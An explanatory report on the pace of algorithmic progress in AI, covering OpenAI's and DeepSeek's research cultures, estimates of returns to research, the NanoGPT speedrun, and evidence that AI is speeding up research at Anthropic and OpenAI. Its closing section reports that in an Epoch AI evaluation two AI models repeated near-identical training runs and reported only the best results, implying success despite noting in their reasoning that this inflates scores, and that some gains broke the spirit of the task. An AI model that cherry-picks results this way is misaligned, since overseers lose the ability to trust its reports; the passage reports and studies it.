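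This history is good evidence that decisions about research matter. Sutskever points out that o1's reasoning training didn't need record amounts of compute, so several other companies could have paid for it. He also notes that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. AlexNet needed only two chips. Compute alone can't explain why particular groups made these advances first.

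But the story depends heavily on a few people. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, months before o1 came out. If the bet succeeded because of his and Pachocki's judgement, the company's hiring may explain the success better than its culture does.

OpenAI also seems to have neglected pretraining, the method that had made it famous, perhaps because of its early focus on reasoning. Its loss curve hardly moved for most of 2023 to 2025, and Chen said in December 2025 that the company had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining team. By then, Google's Gemini 3 was strong enough that Chen had to answer questions about it.

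### DeepSeek's efficiency work

DeepSeek started with less compute and worked mainly on making models cheaper to train and run. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much compute as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, or four times as much in total. DeepSeek therefore had much catching up to do with existing methods, as well as new ideas to find.

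DeepSeek's best-known invention is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the memory a model keeps of earlier text. Liang said a young researcher had studied how attention designs were changing and decided to try an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, combined multi-head latent attention with a mixture-of-experts design. According to ChinaTalk's translation, the new attention design needs 5 to 13% as much memory as the usual one. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventh the price of Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this still left a small profit.

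DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024, with a reported training cost of $5.58 million. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get this figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the figure misleading because it leaves out research, experiments and data. That is a little unfair, because DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure did not include earlier research and experiments.

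The omitted costs were probably much larger than the reported one. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as the final runs in the table above, the total would have been about $25 million to $58 million. The true figure may be higher. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. That many chips could have supplied V3's 2.8 million chip-hours in 56 hours.

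Amodei argues that V3's low cost was also roughly what the existing trend predicted. He assumes that training costs fall by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model should cost 3 to 4 times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 9 to 12 months earlier. He also judges V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of 2 in compute, so V3 could be expected to cost up to 8 times less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so he calls V3 "on-trend at best".

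Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, and the yearly factor of 4 is his own guess. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With a factor of 3, V3 would be expected to cost about 4.6 to 6 times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 actually cost 5.4 times less. V3 was still impressive, and Amodei praises its engineering, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's culture produces gains faster than the field as a whole.

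DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for its reasoning model R1 at $294,000, about 5% of V3's training cost. That figure again covers only the successful runs, and it excludes the cost of training V3 itself. DeepSeek has since continued this kind of work. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used a form of attention that draws on only part of the earlier text, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half.

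### Two different ways of working

DeepSeek seems to be run much more loosely than OpenAI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that employees could use the company's chips without approval and work with any colleague, since there were no separate departments. In *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, Royle (2026) quotes a transcript obtained by Tencent's news service in which Liang says that employees have no performance targets and rarely work overtime. He wants assigned work to take up at most half their time.

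OpenAI ranks its projects centrally, and Chen describes a competition for chips in which people try to make backroom deals. If both this system and DeepSeek's produce important improvements, the details of either one are probably not essential. Both let researchers start projects nobody assigned, then concentrate people and compute on the ideas that look promising. Liang is clear that DeepSeek allocates these resources from the top down.

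It is also unclear whether limited compute made DeepSeek more inventive. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was chips, not money, and that it needed new designs to get more from limited resources. Amodei disagrees because he thinks DeepSeek's total resources were not very different from those of American laboratories. Liang had earlier argued that more investment doesn't mean more innovation, but in June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, according to The Information.

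### How quickly rivals matched o1

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and hid the model's full chains of thought. This bought it very little time.

| Reasoning model | Developer | First release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 14 weeks |
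| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 24 weeks |

The earliest of these were previews, and not all of them equalled o1. But Amodei describes R1 as essentially a replication of o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. He attributes the speed to a temporary "crossover point". Reinforcement learning was so new that small amounts of compute brought large gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could build a model of this kind. He expected this to end as spending rose.

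Ten weeks is a short time to start a research programme, train a model and release it, so DeepSeek and others had probably been working on similar methods already. If so, reasoning models were close to a simultaneous discovery, and the field would have had them in 2025 even without OpenAI's bet.

Alternatively, rivals may have learned quickly from o1 itself. Sutskever notes that a new product may not reveal how it works, but everyone can see from it that something different is possible, which helps them decide where to look. Ideas also spread through papers, rumours and the outputs of the leading models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

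A single discovery doesn't give a laboratory a long lead. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available within a year. A laboratory with a superior culture would have to keep making discoveries before its rivals, perhaps one a year or more, to stay ahead through its ideas alone.

### People, published ideas and luck

OpenAI grew while its culture supposedly stayed the same. Chen recalls that it had about 20 people when he joined in 2018. By late 2025 it had about 500 in research alone, and its compute had grown much faster than its staff. A laboratory with 25 times as many people and far more chips should find more improvements even if its methods are no better than anyone else's.

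Researchers also take what they know with them when they leave. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. The same people succeeded at both companies, which is some evidence that a good research culture exists. But no single company owns that culture if a group of employees can take it to a competitor.

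Higher pay doesn't always draw researchers away, though. Chen says that before Meta had hired anyone from OpenAI, it tried to recruit half of his direct reports, and all of them refused. He also says OpenAI keeps people without matching Meta's offers. His account is incomplete, since Meta did hire others from OpenAI, as well as Sutskever's co-founder at SSI.

The list of successes also depends on who compiles it. Google produced the transformer, which GPT depends on, and the first results on prompting models to reason step by step. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake made by OpenAI. These were among the largest gains up to 2023, and by that count Google and DeepMind have a better record than OpenAI. OpenAI later made a very large contribution with reasoning models, which Epoch AI finds were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

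Two discoveries would be weak evidence in any case. Suppose five laboratories are equally good and equally likely to make each big discovery. The chance that the same laboratory makes two in a row is 1 in 5. People would then find things to admire in that laboratory's habits, even though it was no better than the others. Three in a row would be more convincing, with a chance of 1 in 25, as long as nobody chose the discoveries after seeing who had made them.

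### Disappointing runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only five months after its own o1, but o3 soon outperformed GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within five months. OpenAI could roughly predict the model's loss from a series of smaller runs, but it couldn't predict from them that a different kind of training would soon offer much more for the money.

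Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, shows that compute and published ideas aren't enough to keep producing improvements. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and used the same general mixture-of-experts approach as DeepSeek-V3, but the models disappointed many users. Meta submitted a specially tuned version to a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second, but the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family.

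If inputs alone determined results, Meta should have done better than DeepSeek. Something about its people, priorities or organisation presumably went wrong, though outsiders can't tell which. This is probably better evidence that culture matters than any of the successes, because nobody cited Meta as an example of a bad laboratory before the results came in.

Efficiency also varies a lot within companies. Mertens and colleagues found very large differences between models even after allowing for the developer, the date and the compute. Some of these differences were intentional, since a developer may make one model for speed and another for ability. But if culture were the main cause, models from the same company should be more alike.

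### How to separate culture from inputs

Laboratories already have much of the evidence. OpenAI's list of 300 projects presumably records what each one set out to do and how much compute it received, and Chen says that failed bets still lead to useful write-ups. If several laboratories shared such records, an outsider could calculate how much improvement each laboratory got per unit of experiment compute and per researcher. A real cultural advantage would produce a difference that lasts for several years. If the best laboratory in one year were usually average in the next, luck would be the better explanation.

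A change in resources can also help show whether culture or inputs matter more. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and DeepSeek received its first outside money. If their rate of improvement rises in proportion, inputs are probably the main constraint. SSI is a test of the opposite case, a laboratory with less money. It had raised $3 billion in total by November 2025, while Dwarkesh Patel cited estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever argues that SSI has enough compute to prove its ideas because the larger laboratories divide theirs among many products and projects. A major discovery at SSI would be good evidence that judgement can make up for a smaller budget, but a failure would be harder to interpret.

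Tracking researchers who change employers would help to separate talent from culture. If they keep finding improvements at the same rate, the talent was theirs, but if their output moves towards the level of their new colleagues, the workplace matters. So far, too few cases have been well documented to tell.

The cleanest test would be a contest in which teams from different laboratories start from the same public recipe, have access to the same published ideas, and each use, say, 10^22 FLOP for experiments. An independent group would then train a model with each team's final recipe at 10^23 FLOP and measure the compute-equivalent gains. The organisers could repeat the contest with new team members from the same laboratories to see whether any advantage stayed with the laboratory or depended on particular people.

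## Are improvements getting harder to find?

Each further gain in efficiency seems to take more research than the last. Algorithms have kept improving at a fairly steady rate, but laboratories' research staff and experiment compute have grown several-fold a year. It is much less clear how fast the difficulty is rising, because there is little data on research effort or its results, and nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

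### A model of research

Economists describe this problem with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, S is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly further gains get harder as efficiency rises. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

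The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. In the simplest case both exponents are 1, so r is 1 and the growth rate is θS/A. If research input and efficiency both double in a year, S/A stays the same, so efficiency can keep doubling every year for as long as input does. If input stays constant, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four.

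The table shows how this changes with r, keeping λ at 1.

| r | Years for the first three doublings with constant input | Yearly growth in input needed to keep doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 16 | 4 times |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1, 1.4, 2 | 1.4 times |

When λ is 1, the equation also implies that each doubling of cumulative research eventually brings r doublings of efficiency. Gains get harder to find whenever β is above zero, even if r is large. The value r = 1 matters mainly for the case where AI systems do all the research. Better algorithms would then add to the research input, and progress would speed up only if r were above 1.

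If input and efficiency both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Most estimates use some version of this ratio.

### The pattern in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied several technologies, including computer chips, crops and medicines, and found that research effort had to keep rising to sustain the same rate of progress. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

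Chips also show that ideas can get much harder to find while returns stay high. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled just over 4 times, so r was about 5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that the same study implies an r of only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and that Epoch AI's own replication gives 0.25.

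For a laboratory to triple efficiency every year, research input would have to grow by about 25% a year if algorithms were like chips, but about 30-fold a year if they were like the wider economy.

### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves the program's play, and Erdil and colleagues converted these improvements into equivalent gains in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Their estimate of r, the returns to research, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably a little below 1 but could be above it.

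Progress on the chess engine Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. The basic equation doesn't allow for such jumps, so Erdil and colleagues extended it to include them. A new approach can make gains easy to find again after they have become hard to find with the old one, and a smooth curve fitted to progress under the old approach won't predict when this will happen.

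Data on AI itself are much scarcer. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and for two kinds of mathematical software, and all four median estimates were above 1. But they measured input by counting the researchers who had written relevant papers, and they had only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so they couldn't check whether the equation fitted at all.

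*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes similar estimates and adds estimates for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90% intervals.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | 1.2 or more | 0.73 to 2.09 for one, 0.38 to 2.71 for the other |

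The estimate for language models looks high enough to rule out an r below 1, but it depends on using published papers as the measure of research. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure based on OpenAI's growth after November 2022. They used growth rates in natural logarithms of 1.3 a year for compute spending (3.7 times a year), 0.85 for staff (2.3 times) and 1.1 for efficiency (3 times). They weighted the inputs by their estimated shares of research spending, about two thirds for compute and one third for staff:

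input growth = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

That is half the estimate from counting papers. If research input grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year for three years while efficiency keeps tripling yearly, each tripling takes about 32 times as much research at the end as it did at the start.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get almost the same answer for frontier laboratories. They assume that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. But r depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, and those estimates vary widely. If inputs triple each year, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year gives an r of 0.83, and a gain of 10 times a year, Anson Ho's best guess for the whole of training, gives 2.1. A gain of 1.5 times a year, which Cunningham and colleagues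 cite for pretraining at small scale, gives 0.37.

The older estimates have the same problem. Hernandez and Brown found that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI later estimated that it doubled every nine. With the same research input, the slower rate gives an r 44% lower.

### Which way the estimates are wrong

OpenAI's progress depends on ideas from universities and other companies as well as on its own staff and compute. Ho and Whitfill think that research outside the leading laboratories has probably grown more slowly. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of input and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training, which is another reason r could be higher.

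Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale, so the estimates attribute to researchers gains that depended partly on having more chips. If compute stopped growing, r would be lower. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Forethought is fairly optimistic about returns to research. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from AI systems doing research could overcome the rising difficulty of finding improvements. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the probability that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, at about 60%. They expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits. The 60% is a judgement, because the data are too thin to support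 a firmer estimate.

### More researchers, fewer directions

Counting researchers can overstate research input if they crowd into the same area. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues looked for such crowding in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They found that 54% of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. The keywords in the papers' abstracts also became more concentrated after 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. Concentration rose from 0.26 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means every keyword is used equally and values near 1 mean a few keywords dominate.

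Lu and colleagues treated every noun in regular use as an idea and tracked when each one appeared and when it fell out of use. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, but declined after each rise. The number of ideas in use also fell at the end of each cycle, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. Lu and colleagues conclude that a bigger breakthrough uses up more of the variety of ideas that the next one would draw on.

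Nouns are weak evidence for this conclusion. A field with a settled vocabulary may introduce fewer new words while its methods keep improving, and published papers leave out much of what the leading laboratories do. The study also doesn't measure efficiency, which kept rising over these years. It better supports the narrower claim that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of directions they explore, which would mean a λ below 1 in the equation.

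### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Research input combines people with experiment compute, so its growth depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs the two in a fixed ratio, whatever their prices. If σ is 2.5, the laboratory uses about 27% more compute per researcher when the relative cost of researchers rises by 10%.

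Suppose a laboratory has a fixed amount of experiment compute but can add as many researchers as it likes. If σ is 1 or more, its research input can grow without limit. If σ is below 1, input approaches a ceiling. The usual formula is

S = (wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers and w is the weight on compute. Both inputs start at 1. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, S approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses this value of ρ and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and falls to 2 when σ is 0.5.

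Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Their data on staff, wages, compute prices and training runs gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

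They ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers:

| Unit of compute | Estimated σ | Standard error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.58 | 0.34 | Researchers can replace compute fairly easily |
| Experiments near the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 | Researchers can hardly replace compute at all |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

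The answers differ because FLOP got cheaper while frontier-size experiments got more expensive. In response to cheaper FLOP, laboratories used far more of them per employee and spent a larger share of their money on compute, as one would expect if compute could replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers were a good replacement for experiments, spending should have shifted towards researchers, but laboratories spent a rising share of their money on experiments.

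Neither version is convincing. If FLOP were the right unit, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate much, but it moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The second version has worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute for only one company and year, OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

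The ratio of one third is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

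History gives some reason to doubt a very low σ. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude at the leading laboratories, and neither compute nor research labor has obviously become a hard limit on what the other can contribute. This argument is weaker if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because the number of useful experiments per researcher may then have changed much less than compute per researcher.

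### Harder ideas or bigger experiments?

The choice of unit also affects whether ideas seem to have become harder to find. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew by a factor of 3.7 a year. If its largest training runs grew by a factor of 5 a year, matching the general trend, the number of frontier-size experiments it could run fell by about a quarter each year. With the same weights as before, its total research input then grew by only about 8% a year, mostly from hiring.

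If efficiency tripled each year with almost constant input, ideas would hardly be getting harder to find, and laboratories would need bigger budgets mainly because each test cost more. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI's own runs didn't grow that steadily and researchers can learn a lot from small models. But the two explanations for bigger budgets lead to different predictions if training runs stop growing. Tests would stop getting more expensive, while ideas would keep getting harder to find.

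Ho and Whitfill also consider the case where experiment compute stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows. Even if σ is 1, only the researchers' third of the input can increase, so the effective return is a third of r. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and their estimate based on OpenAI's growth to about 0.3.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that has produced an unusually well-documented series of improvements to one training recipe. Contestants race to train a language model on FineWeb text, using eight H100 chips, until its loss on held-out text reaches 3.28. The model has about 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change the model's design, the optimiser and the code, and each new record starts from the public code of the previous one.

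The speedrun started from a 2024 version of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, 36 people had contributed to 77 records and cut the time to 1 minute 26 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the middle of this period, when the record stayed near 3 minutes for about half a year before falling again.

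| Period | Record time | Speedup | Average time to halve the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 15 times | 2 months |
| January to October 2025 | 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3 times | 25 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 minutes 20 seconds to 1 minute 26 seconds | 1.6 times | 7 months |

Progress was very fast at first, nearly stopped, and then partly recovered. But calendar time is a poor measure of effort, because interest in a contest varies. Plotting training time against the number of records so far instead, with both on logarithmic scales, gives a slope of about −0.80 up to record 12 and −0.53 after it. Doubling the number of records therefore cut training time by about 43% in the first phase and 31% in the second.

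If every record took the same amount of work, these slopes would correspond to an r of 0.80 and then 0.53. That is a big assumption. Later records may have taken more work, in which case returns fell further, or contestants may have started submitting smaller changes that took less work.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, methods adapted from earlier work for a 3-fold one, and methods invented during the contest for a 1.6-fold one. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a new invention, the optimiser Muon, compared with about a third of the later records.

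The third record introduced Muon, which has been the most influential invention outside the contest because developers later used it to train much larger models such as GLM-4.5. Record 12 achieved a 30% speedup with FlexAttention, a newly released tool for running different kinds of attention efficiently. Late inventions include a method that looks up extra information for each pair of neighbouring tokens and adds it throughout the network.

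Changes to the network's architecture contributed the most. They dominated the early records. Later records came mostly from changes to attention and to how the chips share the work, and the more recent ones from better optimisers and lower-level code. Simple or moderately difficult changes produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Claude helped sort the records into these categories, and many borderline cases could have been placed in a different one.

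Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Faster code and better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1, partly because the 2024 starting point was already well optimised in both respects.

Improvements slowed partly because contestants started with years of other people's published research that nobody had yet applied to this recipe, and they used most of it within a few months. A 31-fold gain in 22 months works out to about 6.5-fold a year. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is about 1.6-fold a year, which is probably closer to the rate at which the field produced the ideas.

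### What a small contest can show

The speedrun holds the model's size and the training text nearly constant. It therefore leaves out two of the main sources of progress in language models: better data and improvements that help only in large runs. The contest resembles a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. A laboratory that keeps scaling up meets new problems at each size, and some may have easy solutions that nobody had reason to look for before. Returns to research could therefore fall more slowly at the frontier than in the speedrun.

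Some of the gains may not carry over to large models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that certain changes are unlikely to. In one test, however, the gains were only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. Karpathy's nanochat, the small project that matches GPT-2, also uses many methods from the speedrun, according to a post quoted in Willison (2026). But all of these models are tiny by current standards.

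Contestants can also tune a recipe to reach the fixed target, a loss of 3.28, without making the recipe better for any other purpose. As runs get shorter, loading the data and preparing the code take up a larger share of the time, so run time becomes a worse measure of how efficiently the model learns.

The biggest gap in the record is the failed attempts. Without them, nobody can calculate how much research each gain took, which r depends on. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a rare figure for a related contest, in which contestants try to use as few training steps as possible and can change only the optimiser and a few other settings. Over two weeks, AI agents run by the company made about 10,000 training runs, used about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, and lowered the best result from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

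That is a 2% gain. The agents may have used some of the compute to rediscover what people already knew, and they may search less efficiently than experts. No comparable count exists for the early records, so even this figure can't show how much harder gains have become to find.

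## Is AI now speeding up the search for better algorithms?

AI is probably already speeding up the search, mostly by doing the engineering that experiments require. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before, and METR thinks AI is the main reason. But agents working alone are still bad at inventing new training methods, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence private.

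### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for the work.

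The main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the data and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

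Other ways of doing the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI's scores for released Claude models also imply a speed-up of about 1.7, so the acceleration doesn't depend on Anthropic's own index.

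A single jump could explain part of the speedup. In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, which are apparently larger than its earlier ones. dprkay found that a jump at that point, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, also fits the data well. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can't repeat the jump without another, larger model.

The estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic said in a document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that document. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

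### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about the 80%.

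nostalgebraist's rival explanation, a delayed benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, has some support. If reasoning models and then AI assistance had each doubled the speed of progress, the whole frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before, and it isn't. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, but it would also fit if Anthropic simply uses AI more effectively than its competitors.

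Growth in experiment compute could also explain part of the change. METR ruled out training compute, but a laboratory can run many more experiments without making its final training runs any larger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to do this, since faster researchers need more compute to test their ideas. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

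software progress = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1. If research compute also grows fourfold, progress speeds up by a factor of 4. Tadepalli estimates that when such growth is included, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably count the whole gain as an effect of AI. But separating the effect of AI from that of compute matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress considerably even if researchers kept their AI tools.

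### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026) rightly warns in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures running time, not output. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a full workday to the total.

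At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By August, the median researcher's use cost over $600 a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users were above $7,000. OpenAI counts infrastructure engineers and project managers as researchers, so these figures cover more than the people who design experiments.

The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August 2026. More compute could again be the reason, since OpenAI's supply had grown a lot since 2025. There is better evidence that agents help: several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fixing broken experiments is tedious and delays a lot of research, and agents seem to do it well.

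AI agents play a much smaller part in deciding what to study. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text they produced. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), an update dated 18 November, added measures including lines of code changed and the company's own version of the ECI. The results varied a lot between kinds of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

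These success rates are far below what benchmarks would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. A forecast based on benchmark results was 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The figure was about 12 minutes (133 times less) in OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes in Google's.

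Some of that gap arises because benchmark designers choose problems with a clear solution, while real requests can be vague or impossible. That makes an 80% success rate on real requests hard to reach, whatever the length of the task. OpenAI's models may also be behind Anthropic's. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is still useful when a researcher can run several agents at once and quickly tell which attempts have failed.

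### Can AI invent a training method by itself?

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents must invent, without human help, a method for training a model after pretraining that beats a strong existing method. That existing method was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave the agents no internet access and chose models that had not seen the SDPO paper in training.

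GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for that and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch AI estimated 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

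Both models' reports nonetheless implied success. The models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, even though their own reasoning mentioned that this would inflate the scores. If the results of identical runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A person therefore has to check the work, which uses up some of the time saved.

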